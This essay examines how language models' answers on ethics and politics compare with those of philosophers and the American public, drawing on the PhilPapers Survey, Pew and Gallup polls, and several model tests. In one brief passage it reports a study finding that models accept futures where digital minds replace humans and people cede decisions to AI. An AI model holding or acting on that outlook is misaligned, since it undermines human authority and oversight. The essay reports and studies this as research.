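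How much this happens in commercial models is less certain because their training data is secret. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, matched state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3–10% of the time, so their training data evidently included some of it. Nine people compared commercial models' answers about China without knowing which language each was originally in, and they judged the one originally in Chinese more favorable in about three-quarters of cases.

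The same study compared 37 countries and found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. People in those countries may also write favorably about their governments out of fear or conviction, and a model would learn from that writing as well as from official media. All of this evidence concerns attitudes to governments. The same process probably affects opinions on abortion and euthanasia too, but the study did not test them.

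Talkie is a model trained only on text from before 1931. In a test by The Economist, reported by Why Evolution Is True, its answers described God as extremely important and the model itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". They also favored law and order more strongly than those of any of the leading models. Talkie presumably differs from those models in size and training method too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, its answers are what one would expect from British books of the 1920s, and its training text seems the most likely source.

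Talkie shows that training on a very different body of text can produce very different values. But current models probably learn from much the same internet, about half of which is in English. That could explain why so many of them are in the same corner of the map, though it doesn't explain as well why two DeepSeek models are at opposite ends of an axis.

### Post-training and other suspected causes

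Tunguz attributes the distance between the two DeepSeek models to different post-training choices. This is plausible but unproven, because DeepSeek may also have changed the training text between versions. The OpinionQA results also point to post-training, since OpenAI's base and post-trained models resembled different groups. OpenAI's description of the people it hired to rate answers is consistent with this explanation. They were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over, an age group that all the models matched badly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the models simply absorbed these raters' opinions, because OpenAI trained its commercial models with other data and raters that it did not disclose.

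Haslett and colleagues offer several explanations for the American tilt of Chinese models, all of which they acknowledge are speculative. One is that the models were trained on English text. Another is that Chinese companies may have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. The near-identical positions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on The Economist's map are weak evidence for this, because 25 models make 300 pairs, and a few close pairs are likely by chance on a two-dimensional map.

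They also suggest that developers' efforts to make models harmless could explain the high ratings for care, since avoiding harm and caring for people are closely related. This explanation fits the results on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire well, but it does much less to explain why models are tolerant of casual sex.

Why Evolution Is True blames the models' tilt on the people who build them, saying that they are academics with progressive views. That can't be the only cause, because Chinese companies' models mostly have the same tilt, and so does Grok on social issues, though its owner is not a progressive. But developers' intentions clearly matter on particular subjects. When The Economist asked about Taiwan's independence, the Chinese model's answer was strongly at odds with the others'.

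Governments can also be responsible for such answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that models inherit, for example from training text, and restrictions that the state requires companies to impose. China's rules also call for models to reflect socialist values. Haslett and colleagues' results suggest that the rules have done little to make Chinese models answer like Chinese people on sex, divorce or corporal punishment, perhaps because officials care less about those subjects than about Taiwan.

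A cleaner test of post-training would be to take one base model, post-train two copies with raters of different political views, and give both copies the same survey. Any difference between their answers would then have to come from the raters. Comparisons of finished commercial models can't isolate the cause like this, however many models they include.

### Are models simply educated, secular liberals?

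Most models give answers closest to those of people with socially liberal views, particularly in the United States and other rich Western countries. People often say more specifically that models share the outlook of educated, secular liberals, and the evidence is stronger for some of these three traits than for others.

"Liberal" is the best-supported label for the models' views on social questions. It fits the 2023 OpenAI models, nearly all of the models in The Economist's voter test, and the Chinese models' answers about sex and corporal punishment. The models are more divided on economic questions, as their answers about the deserving rich show. DeepSeek V3.2 is an exception on social questions, and Grok 4.7's Republican endorsements don't fit any simple label well.

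Most models fall on the secular side of the cultural map, but there are exceptions. Grok and one of the two DeepSeek models were on the traditional side. In 2023, the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of conservatives on religion, though closest to those of non-religious people overall. A model can give respectful answers about faith without expressing the moral views that often go with it, so its answers about religion don't reliably predict its answers about abortion.

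The evidence on education is older and comes from OpinionQA, which found that post-trained models resembled educated people consistently across topics. But educated Americans are also more liberal on many issues, including the death penalty, so a model that gave liberal answers would resemble them even if education itself made no difference. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare a model's answers with those of graduates and non-graduates who share the same politics. If the model matched liberal graduates and liberal non-graduates equally well, describing it as educated would add nothing to describing it as liberal.

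A model that gives the same answer on every run does not resemble a cross-section of liberals, who are divided even on the death penalty.

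## Model answers against the PhilPapers Survey

Bourget and Chalmers published their questions along with philosophers' answers, so anyone can put the same questions to a model and compare. Most of these tests have been small and informal. The early ones are nearly useless as evidence about ethics, but in the later ones, models agreed with each other on many questions that divide philosophers.

### An early test on GPT-3

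*What does AI believe in?* describes a test of four OpenAI models in December 2022. The largest was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that also appeared in OpinionQA. The test used the 30 questions from the 2009 survey, in the form "Which stance about free will is more persuasive: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" If a model didn't choose a stance, it was asked in a second prompt which one was "more rationally justified".

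According to the paper, text-davinci-003 matched philosophers on 16 of the 30 questions (53%), but the paper names only ten shared views. The other matches are presumably questions on which philosophers had no clear favorite and the model gave no clear answer.

A looser count, which treats a question as a match if either side has no definite answer, gives 90%. A model that never answered would score 100%. The smaller models scored about 70%, and the paper concludes that more complex models are closer to philosophers. However, text-davinci-003 gave no definite answer more often than the others, which raised its score.

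There was almost nothing to compare on ethics, because the model's answers favored no position on moral realism, normative ethics, political philosophy or the trolley problem under either prompt. Only one of the ten agreements concerned ethics, and it was about what moral statements mean.

### Five models in January 2025

By January 2025, models would take sides, at least when the prompt invited them to imagine having opinions. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* gives five models' answers to the survey's 40 main questions, six of which cover the main disputes about ethics and politics. Two of the six are the trolley problem and the footbridge case (pushing a man to save the five). The normative ethics question is what makes acts right. Consequentialists say it is their outcomes, deontologists say that duties and rights can forbid an act even when it would have the best outcome,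 and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The meta-ethics question is whether there are moral facts, as realists say and anti-realists deny. The moral judgment question is what people express when they call something wrong. Cognitivists say it is a belief, which can be true or false, and non-cognitivists say it is something else, such as disapproval. The political philosophy question is which value should guide politics. Egalitarians emphasize equality, libertarians individual liberty, and communitarians the shared life and values of a community.

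The table compares the models' answers with those of philosophers, who could endorse more than one view.

| Question | Philosophers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | Switch 63.4%, don't switch 13.3% | Switch | Switch | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Footbridge | Don't push 56.0%, push 22.0% | Don't push | Push | Don't push | Don't push | Don't push |
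| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Virtue ethics | Consequentialism and deontology | Consequentialism |
| Meta-ethics | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% | Realism | Realism | Realism | Realism | Realism |
| Moral judgment | Cognitivism 69.3%, non-cognitivism 20.7% | Cognitivism | Cognitivism | Cognitivism | Cognitivism | Cognitivism |
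| Political philosophy | Egalitarianism 44.0%, communitarianism 27.3%, libertarianism 13.4% | Egalitarianism | Egalitarianism | Egalitarianism | Egalitarianism (leaning) | Egalitarianism |

The models all gave the same answer to four of the six questions, and each time it was the most common answer among philosophers. Five philosophers picked at random would all favor moral realism only about 9% of the time (0.621⁵) and egalitarianism less than 2% of the time. The models also all chose internalism about moral motivation, the view that judging an act right is enough to give a person some motivation to do it. Philosophers are almost evenly split on this view, with 41.0% for it and 39.3% against.

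The models did disagree on normative ethics, but the theories they chose poorly predicted their verdicts. Grok-2, the only model to choose consequentialism outright, refused to push the man. GPT-4o chose virtue ethics but opted to push him because that would minimize harm. DeepSeek-R1 said that rules guide action "even in trolley scenarios", but it chose to switch the trolley and gave a consequentialist reason. A deontologist can consistently switch, for instance by arguing that the one person's death is a side effect rather than the means of saving the five, but DeepSeek-R1 didn't argue that.

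The moral theory a model names is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will judge a case. *LLMs views on philosophy 2026*, a later LessWrong post about a similar test, found that models favored moral generalism, roughly the view that morality rests on general principles, less than philosophers did. The post suggests that companies train models on many particular cases with no clear principle behind them. That would also explain the mismatch between the theories models name and the verdicts they give, though nobody has tested this explanation.

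### What one run can show

The January 2025 post gives one set of answers per model, so it can't show which answers were stable. For example, GPT-4o chose to push the man in that post, but when the 2026 test ran each model five times at the default temperature, no model, including GPT-4o, chose to push him in any run. All of them chose to switch the trolley every time.

If GPT-4o had the same chance of pushing in both tests, the probability of one push followed by five runs without one would be at most about 7%, reached when that chance is one in six. The wording or the version of the model may therefore well have made a difference. But the push stands out among 200 answers in the first test, and a few flukes are likely in a set that large. Under either explanation, the push is poor evidence that GPT-4o had a settled view.

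Five runs is also a small sample, since a model that switches the trolley only 55% of the time will do so in all five runs about 5% of the time.

The first test also apparently put all the questions in one prompt, in alphabetical order, so earlier answers could influence later ones. GPT-4o's reason for switching the trolley begins "Again, minimizing harm", although its footbridge answer came 27 questions earlier. Asking each question in a new conversation would prevent this. The order matters especially for the trolley problem, since philosophers who saw the footbridge case first were less willing to switch.

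The prompt's hypothetical wording ("if you had opinions") may also lead a model to take the question as being about popular views and answer accordingly. Grok-2, for example, explained that switching the trolley "is often seen as moral" and that ethical intuition "often opposes" pushing the man, which are both reports of what people think. The 2026 test's repeated runs can't rule out this misreading, because a model can misread a question the same way every time.

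### Agreement where philosophers divide

In 2026, David Freeborn tested frontier models on the same 2020 questionnaire. The main finding, quoted by Northeastern University, was that models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". Freeborn calls this compressing "the disagreement space". The result surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different.

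Freeborn also found that the models clearly disagreed with philosophers on some topics, including eating animals and which concept in ethics is the most basic. On the latter, the models preferred reasons (the considerations for or against an act) to value (what is good or bad).

The January 2025 answers already show the same compression. All five models favored the same answer on 24 of the 40 questions, counting "leaning toward" a view as favoring it. In all 24 cases, that answer was also the most common one among philosophers in 2020, although fewer than half of philosophers held it on eight of those questions.

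Individual models also gave philosophers' most common answers more often than individual philosophers did. Excluding the question about philosophical methods, which invites several answers, leaves 39 questions. Each model gave the most common answer on 30 to 34 of them, counting combined answers that included it. The average philosopher does so on about 21, judging by the published percentages.

Other tests have also found agreement among models. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a comparison of five models on ten statements that polarize Americans, such as the claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old. Many of these statements have well-established answers, so agreement on them is expected and is only weak evidence that the models would agree on political philosophy.

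In a better test, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models from six companies ten times each, using 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and society. The models agreed on about half of the survey's 119 positions. Their largest disagreements included collectivism, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed, and whether morality has a transcendent source.

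"About half" probably overstates the agreement, because a position also counted as agreed if no model ever endorsed it. If four models choose the first of three options and four choose the second, they are evenly split, but the third option still counts as agreement. This survey also has no human results, so we can't tell whether people would agree less. The results still suggest that models' agreement on the PhilPapers questions doesn't extend to all questions.

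### Possible explanations for the agreement

Companies train their models on much the same text, so the models probably absorb the same views. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) says that models' outputs reflect the distribution of views in their training text. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models reasoned about ethics in broadly similar ways, and attributed their knowledge of philosophy to their training text. The models recognized the trolley problem and related it to the standard ethical theories before they chose an answer.

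But shared text alone doesn't explain the unanimity. If 44% of the relevant text favored egalitarianism and models chose it at the same rate, five models would rarely all choose it. Something else must lead models to choose the most common view almost every time.

A tendency to pick the most common view would produce that result. Training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer, as it did with text-davinci-003 in OpinionQA, and that answer will often be the one its training text supports most. All 24 unanimous answers fit this explanation. Models could also have learned the answers more directly, since the survey's results are on the internet.

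Some other answers differed from the most common view among philosophers. In January 2025, four of the five models chose the view that laws of nature merely describe regularities, which 31.3% of philosophers accept, while 54.3% accept the rival view. Four also chose platonism (the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist), and four chose the view that a person would survive teletransportation into a body made of new matter. Both were the most common views among philosophers in 2009 but had narrowly lost that place by 2020. The models' answers may reflect older text, but two questions are very little evidence.

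Picking philosophers' most common view explains the newer models' answers less well than the older models'. In *LLMs views on philosophy 2026*, 83% of the newer models' answers favored revising racial categories, compared with 32% of philosophers. The newer models also leaned toward the view that there is little philosophical knowledge, while philosophers lean toward there being a lot. These models may still be following a majority among some other group of writers.

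Freeborn suggests system prompts as another possible cause of the agreement. These are instructions that a company or developer puts before the user's first message, and similar instructions could produce similar answers. But system prompts aren't necessary for agreement, because Lopez-Sola and colleagues found agreement without using any.

Role-play is harder to rule out. Companies train their assistants to be helpful, careful and fair-minded, so different models may be playing much the same character. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models new identities. Telling them "You are a philosopher" changed few of their answers, while "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" changed many more. A 171-word prompt describing a contemplative outlook, with themes such as mindfulness and boundless care, shifted more than half of the positions. The models may therefore already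 answer as a character somewhat like a philosopher, and their answers change when the prompt describes a sufficiently different one.

A moral theory in the prompt can also change a model's answers. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that, on a benchmark of ethical dilemmas, models became much more skeptical of consequentialist arguments after researchers primed them with deontology. Priming them with consequentialism had a weaker effect. This is one reason to apply the agreement only to models' default answers, since different prompts could make their answers diverge.

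There is some direct evidence that post-training moves different companies' models toward the same views. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a questionnaire about what the world is like to a Llama 3.1 base model and an assistant made from it. The base model rated the world about as good, safe and alive (having intentions) as people do. The assistant's ratings were lower on all three and close to the average of the eight models in the main study. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the ratings are not moral judgments, but a similar shift could also make models agree on ethics.

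Post-training can also make models differ. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared models on scenarios that made them trade one value against another. Claude models gave more priority to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's tended to favor efficiency, and Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often emphasized emotional connection. These results show that models trained on similar text can have different priorities, but not how common such differences are, because they come from the scenarios on which models disagreed most.

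These explanations could all be partly right, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training text | Give the questionnaire to base models from several companies | They already lean the same way |
| Post-training | Compare each base model with the assistant made from it | The base models divide and the assistants agree |
| System prompts | Ask with the company's prompt, without it, and with a rival's | The answers change with the prompt |
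| Role-play | Ask the same model as several different characters | Models agree only when they play the same character |
| Picking the most common view | Ask a model what most philosophers think, and separately what it thinks | Its own answer follows its estimate, even where the estimate is wrong |

The last test would work best on new questions, because a model may have memorized the published results. It would also help to ask the model what most members of the public think. If its own answers followed its estimates for philosophers but not those for the public, that would show it was following the majority of philosophers.

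### Rationalists and effective altruists

Freeborn's other main finding is that the models' answers tend to align with "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist" clusters of beliefs. Bayesian rationalists treat beliefs as probabilities to be revised as evidence comes in, and many of them write on LessWrong. Effective altruists, whose movement overlaps a lot with the rationalists', try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and act on their conclusions.

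Newcomb's problem is the best evidence in these surveys for the rationalist label. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In the survey, 39.0% of philosophers would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one. Taking one box is the usual answer on LessWrong. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the site, asks why LessWrong's decision theorists and academic ones disagree so much.

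Models' answers to Newcomb's problem match the view favored on LessWrong, which is to take one box. In January 2025, every model tested except Gemini 1.5 chose one box. In the 2026 test, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, did so in every run.

But rationalists aren't the only people who take one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists 17 groups of philosophers in which at least as many take one box as take two. They include communitarians (84 to 67) and virtue ethicists (112 to 100), two groups not usually associated with LessWrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose both virtue ethics and one box, a combination they share with a good number of philosophers.

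*The AIs seem like EAs* supports the effective altruist label from outside the questionnaire. It describes models' answers about charitable giving and morally good jobs as "highly EA-coded", particularly those about jobs. This description relies on one person's judgment of what an effective altruist would say, although the tendencies seemed to persist when the prompts were changed slightly.

In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) found that models from different companies gave largely similar answers about which causes deserve priority. Their answers were also fairly accepting of futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, and of people giving up decisions to AI, if the gains in welfare were large enough. The answers differed more on human authority and on enforcing a pause in AI development. The test was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and Gundlach calls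 it preliminary.

Models look much less like effective altruists on questions of moral theory. Effective altruism leans strongly toward consequentialism, but Grok-2 was the only model in the 2025 test to choose consequentialism alone, and none of the 2026 models would push one man to save five. This doesn't refute Freeborn, since plenty of effective altruists would also refuse to push him, but it suggests that the resemblance lies mostly in practical priorities, such as where to give money.

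The resemblance might come from the developers, since both movements have many followers in the American AI industry. That explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 poorly, because it comes from a Chinese company and still chose one box in Newcomb's problem and a vegan diet. DeepSeek may have trained it on American models' output, as OpenAI alleges, or all the models' training data may have included the same online arguments.

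Researchers need a reference group to judge how closely models' views resemble those of rationalists and effective altruists. Atheism, physicalism (the view that the mind is physical) and egalitarianism are common among rationalists, but they are also the most common answers among philosophers, and many educated, secular liberals share them. Researchers would have to give the same questionnaire to effective altruists, LessWrong readers, and similar people with no connection to either movement. They could then compare models with each group on the questions that divide the groups, such as Newcomb's problem or how much people today owe to people in the distant future.

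## Questions on which philosophers and the public disagree

Philosophers share many views with educated liberals, so most survey questions can't show which of the two a model resembles. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 66.9% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward atheism and 18.9% toward theism. On economic systems, 53.0% favored socialism and 29.5% capitalism. A model trained only on secular, left-leaning writing that contained no philosophy would still match philosophers on a good part of the survey.

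A separating question is one on which the public and philosophers give clearly different answers, so a model's answer can show which group it is closer to. These questions can still mislead, since philosophers may answer differently simply because they are more liberal than the public. The most useful questions are those on which philosophers differ even from liberal members of the public.

### How much one answer can show

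Views on capital punishment distinguish philosophers from the American public much better than they distinguish philosophers from liberals. Among philosophers, 75.1% call capital punishment impermissible. In the 2026 survey that Oliphant and Cerda describe, 28% of Americans call it morally wrong, but 62% of liberal Democrats oppose it.

Suppose someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to answer like a random philosopher or like a random liberal Democrat. If the model answers "impermissible", the odds move from even to about 1.2 to 1 in favor of the philosopher. The odds would reach 10 to 1 only if the model gave the philosophers' answer to about 12 such questions (1.21¹² is roughly 10). Even that assumes the answers are independent, which moral opinions rarely are.

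The question of eating meat distinguishes philosophers from liberals much better. Only 4% of US adults call it morally wrong, while 44.9% of philosophers favor vegetarianism or veganism. Roughly a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal, so even if all of that 4% were liberal, only about 16% of liberals would hold this view. Philosophers hold it at least 2.8 times as often, and three questions with that ratio would together favor philosophers over liberals by more than 20 to 1.

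These odds are only a rough guide to which questions are worth asking, because a model isn't a random member of any group. But they show why a long questionnaire can contain very little evidence on this point.

### Four applied questions

The table compares the public with philosophers on four applied questions. The public figures on abortion and meat come from Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), those on capital punishment from the survey Oliphant and Cerda describe, and those on genetic engineering from a 2018 Pew survey. The models' answers on eating animals come from *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* and from David Freeborn's test of frontier models.

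| Question | US public | Philosophers | Models' answers | Side models take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment | 68% justified for murder, 28% wrong | 17.7% permissible, 75.1% impermissible | Not in the January 2025 test | Probably the philosophers' |
| Abortion | 52% not wrong, 47% wrong | 81.7% permissible, 13.1% impermissible | Not in the January 2025 test | Probably the philosophers' |
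| Human genetic engineering | 72% accept it to treat a baby's serious disease, 19% to raise intelligence | 64.2% permissible, 19.5% impermissible | Not in the January 2025 test | Unclear |
| Eating animals | 96% not wrong, 4% wrong | 48.0% omnivorism, 26.5% vegetarianism, 18.4% veganism | January 2025: two omnivorism, one vegetarianism, two veganism. Freeborn: vegetarianism or veganism over omnivorism | Mostly against eating meat |

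The word "probably" is there because the evidence is indirect. The January 2025 test used only the survey's 40 main questions, and the first three rows come from the other 60. Freeborn used the same questionnaire, and Northeastern University's list of topics on which models clearly disagreed with philosophers includes neither capital punishment nor abortion. The list gives only examples, so the omission is weak evidence of agreement. Models' general liberal lean also suggests agreement, but it would do so even if they had learned nothing from philosophers.

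**Capital punishment.** The gap between philosophers and Democrats on this question varies by poll. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 33% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 76% of Republicans called the death penalty morally acceptable, according to Bedard. The figure for Democrats is 15 points above the 18% for philosophers. Two months later, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic favored the death penalty for murderers and 48% opposed it, which puts their support 33 points above that of philosophers.

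Wording can't explain all of this difference, because Gallup also gets a low figure when it asks whether people favor the death penalty. *Facts About the Death Penalty* (Anderson, 2025) reports that 32% of Democrats favored it in 2025, down from 56% in 2000. The two pollsters define Democrats differently, since Pew includes people who only lean toward the party. Their survey methods may matter too, since Pew found less support by telephone than online.

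Public support for capital punishment is also falling. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion About Death Penalty* reports that Gallup found 49% in favor and 45% opposed in October 2026, the first time since 1971 that support had fallen below half. The philosophers' figures date from 2020. If the trend continues, the question will distinguish the public from philosophers less well, and a model that opposes capital punishment will look closer to the public even though its view hasn't changed.

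The table also compares American adults with philosophers from many countries. American philosophers were somewhat more likely than others to call capital punishment permissible (a correlation of 0.18), and European philosophers were somewhat less likely (−0.19). The gap between the American public and American philosophers is therefore a little smaller than the one in the table, though still very large.

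**Abortion.** Americans are close to evenly divided on abortion. In Pew Research Center's tables *Americans’ views on the morality of married people having an affair*, which also cover abortion, 47% of adults called having an abortion morally wrong, 21% called it acceptable and 31% said it was not a moral issue. The Washington Times reports Gallup's 2026 figures as 49% acceptable and 41% wrong. Philosophers are about 30 points more permissive than the public by either poll, although they judged only first-trimester abortions.

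Religion probably accounts for a lot of that gap. Among philosophers, accepting abortion and believing in God have a correlation of −0.65, one of the strongest in the survey, so the two answers share about 42% of their variation. A secular model would therefore be likely to call abortion permissible even if its training text had contained no philosophy. "Impermissible" would be more informative about which group the model resembles, because that answer is 3.6 times as common among the public as among philosophers.

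**Human genetic engineering.** The PhilPapers survey asked whether human genetic engineering is permissible without specifying its purpose, which seems to matter most to the public. In Pew's 2018 survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19% thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent. Many people must have approved of the first use but not the second. They could reasonably answer "permissible", "impermissible" or "it depends" to the PhilPapers question, so no single public figure is comparable with the 64.2% of philosophers who answered "permissible".

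The philosophers' figure depends on how it is calculated. Counting people who skipped the question lowers it to 58.8%. It falls to 56.3% among those who had to answer the question and to 53.1% after weighting for specialty and gender, one of the larger corrections on the survey's moral questions. Philosophers who believe in God are also less likely to accept genetic engineering (a correlation of −0.38), so a model's answer of "permissible" would again fit a secular outlook as well as a philosophical one.

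### Eating animals: the public and philosophers

Majority practice and majority opinion agree about meat. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of American adults called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan. The share who think that eating meat is wrong is about the same size. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 4% of adults called it morally wrong in May 2025, 41% called it morally acceptable and 54% said it was not a moral issue. (The published total of 96% for the last two answers differs from their sum because of rounding.)

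Apparently, 54% of Americans don't think eating meat is a moral question. The PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances, and a philosopher who chose omnivorism may have done so after taking the arguments against it seriously. That philosopher and a member of the public who sees no moral question would both count as accepting meat, though they disagree about whether eating it needs a defense.

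Philosophers are almost evenly split on eating meat. Their figures on this question are more reliable than the one on genetic engineering, because the survey asked every respondent about meat. Weighting for specialty and gender changes support for omnivorism by less than a percentage point.

Younger philosophers are more likely to reject eating meat. Year of birth correlates at 0.27 with veganism, the strongest link to age reported in the survey for any view, and at −0.24 with omnivorism. Women are less likely than men to favor omnivorism, and specialists in the philosophy of religion are more likely than other philosophers to favor it. If younger philosophers keep their views as older colleagues retire, omnivorism may already have lost its narrow lead. The first survey didn't include the question, so it can't be used to check this.

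Doubts about animal consciousness don't explain much of the support for omnivorism. In the same survey, 88.6% of philosophers accepted that some cats are conscious, and 65.3% accepted that some fish are. Many philosophers must therefore believe that at least some of the animals people eat are conscious and that eating them is permissible.

### What ethics professors say and do

Ethicists differ from other people much less in their conduct than in their opinions. In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments at American universities how good or bad it is to eat the meat of mammals regularly. Sixty percent of ethicists put it on the bad side of the scale, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy.

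Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked whether respondents had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. Among ethicists, 37% said they had, which was not clearly lower than among the other professors.

The 37% of ethicists who had eaten meat could all have come from the 40% who saw nothing bad in it, so these figures don't prove that any particular ethicist is a hypocrite. But ethicists condemned meat three times as often as professors outside philosophy, so if people usually acted on this opinion, far fewer ethicists should have had meat for dinner.

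In a paper published in 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated an earlier study of ethicists' conduct with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues, but on vegetarianism they reported both stricter opinions and stricter conduct.

Language models learn from what philosophers write, and their training text contains little about what philosophers eat. A model that says eating meat is wrong may therefore be close to many ethicists' stated opinion but not to what a good number of them do.

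### Eating animals: the models

In the January 2025 test, the positions the models chose on eating meat differed more than their explanations did. Gemini 1.5 accepted eating meat but called minimizing animal suffering a crucial ethical factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose vegetarianism, citing the unnecessary suffering caused by industrial farming.

Some of these explanations also fail to support the chosen answer. Claude's objection to industrial farming would apply to most eggs and milk, which vegetarianism permits, but not to meat from an animal that had lived well. GPT-4o, which chose veganism, said it is "better not to participate" in practices that harm animals when alternatives exist. Someone can agree with that and still think eating meat is permissible, just as someone can think it better to give more to charity without thinking it wrong to give less.

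Freeborn's later test points more clearly toward rejecting meat. Freeborn asks, apparently half in jest, whether AIs are showing solidarity with other non-human agents.

A more mundane explanation is that models learn from text that is likely to be much more critical of eating meat than the public is, or even than philosophers are. More than half of Americans think that eating meat is not a moral issue, so they have little reason to write about whether it is moral, while people who think it is seriously wrong write books, articles and long forum posts. No one seems to have tested this on models. Researchers could do so by classifying the position of every document on the subject in an open training collection and comparing the totals with the surveys.

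A third set of answers comes from Qualia Garden, an exploratory comparison of 37 models on 244 questions from surveys of the public and the PhilPapers Survey. Some models chose "Other" on the question about eating animals, with the explanation that they do not eat.

The question's wording encourages this reply, because its main options are the names of diets and a person who answers "vegetarianism" is usually describing what they eat. Developers also train assistants not to claim a body or a personal life, so a model that takes the question to be about its own habits can accurately answer only "Other". But the survey asks what is permissible, and a model can answer that even though it doesn't eat, just as a man can answer a question about abortion.

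These "Other" answers should count as missing data. The 9.9% of philosophers in the "other" category include people who are undecided or hold an alternative view, and a model that says it doesn't eat fits neither group. Treating its answer as neutral would place it between meat-eaters and vegans without justification. Asking "Is it permissible for people to eat meat?" would probably remove most of the problem.

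### Checking Qualia Garden's human figures

Qualia Garden asks the same models questions from surveys of the public and of philosophers, so a model can be compared with both groups without also changing the prompt or the model version.

The size of the comparison is also a reason for caution. With 37 models and 244 questions, there are 9,028 model-question pairs. Testing each pair for an unusual answer at the conventional 5% level would flag about 450 by chance alone. The models' answers also aren't independent of one another. The comparison's results are better for suggesting questions to study than for settling them.

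At least one of Qualia Garden's human figures looks wrong. On an item about same-sex relations, it shows 0% of people answering "always wrong". In May 2025, Pew Research Center found that 41% of US adults called homosexual behavior morally wrong, while 21% called it acceptable and 37% said it was not a moral issue. "Always wrong" is a stricter answer than "morally wrong", so fewer people might choose it, but zero is not credible. Most likely, the category was lost or mislabeled between the original survey and the website.

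An error like this can make a liberal model look much closer to the public than it is. In an invented example, 30% of people answer "always wrong", 60% "not wrong at all" and 10% something in between. A model that always answers "not wrong at all" has an overlap score of 60. If the "always wrong" answers are dropped and the remaining shares are rescaled to total 100%, the "not wrong at all" share rises to 86% and the model's score rises to 86.

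One bad item among 244 would barely change an average, but it could easily change a conclusion about sexual ethics, where there may be only a handful of items. The mistake was easy to spot only because zero is so implausible. If an error had lowered a category from 40% to 25%, the result would have looked normal, so anyone who relies on these comparisons needs to check each human figure against the original survey.

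### Are models more reformist than philosophers?

A model that rejects eating meat disagrees with the public, but its answer is stronger evidence that it resembles a campaigner against meat than a philosopher. Nearly all such campaigners reject eating meat, compared with 44.9% of philosophers, so campaigners are about 2.2 times as likely to give this answer. Vegan campaigners are more than 5 times as likely as philosophers to endorse veganism.

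The January 2025 test is too small to show that models reject meat or choose veganism more often than philosophers do. Three of its five models rejected meat, and at least three of five randomly chosen philosophers would do the same about 40% of the time. Two of the models chose veganism, which at least two of five randomly chosen philosophers would do about 23% of the time.

Freeborn's result is better evidence because it covers a range of newer models and Freeborn considers the disagreement clear. Philosophers are only three points from an even split, so models could favor the other side without differing much from them. But models usually favor the most common answer among philosophers, which here is omnivorism. Whatever makes them follow philosophers on other questions is evidently weaker on this one, or something else outweighs it.

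Answers about capital punishment can't show whether models are more reformist than philosophers, because most philosophers already take the reformers' side. A model that answered "impermissible" on every run would agree with three-quarters of the profession. Its answers would be more uniform than philosophers' answers, but that wouldn't show that its view was more reformist.

Views on abortion are also a poor guide to what a person thinks of how most people live, because there are reformers on both sides. In the United States, some campaign against abortion, which they regard as killing, and others campaign against laws that restrict it. Genetic engineering of humans is not yet common, so we can learn little about a person's view of how most people live from whether they call it permissible.

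Race and gender categories offer a more useful comparison. The survey asked philosophers whether society should preserve, revise or eliminate them.

| Answer | Race categories | Gender categories |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 8.2% | 20.4% |
| Revise | 32.3% | 50.9% |
| Eliminate | 40.4% | 16.3% |

Most philosophers want to revise or eliminate both gender and racial categories, and their most common answer on race is to eliminate the categories. The newer models in the 2026 LessWrong test favored changing racial categories about as often as philosophers did, but they mostly preferred to revise them.

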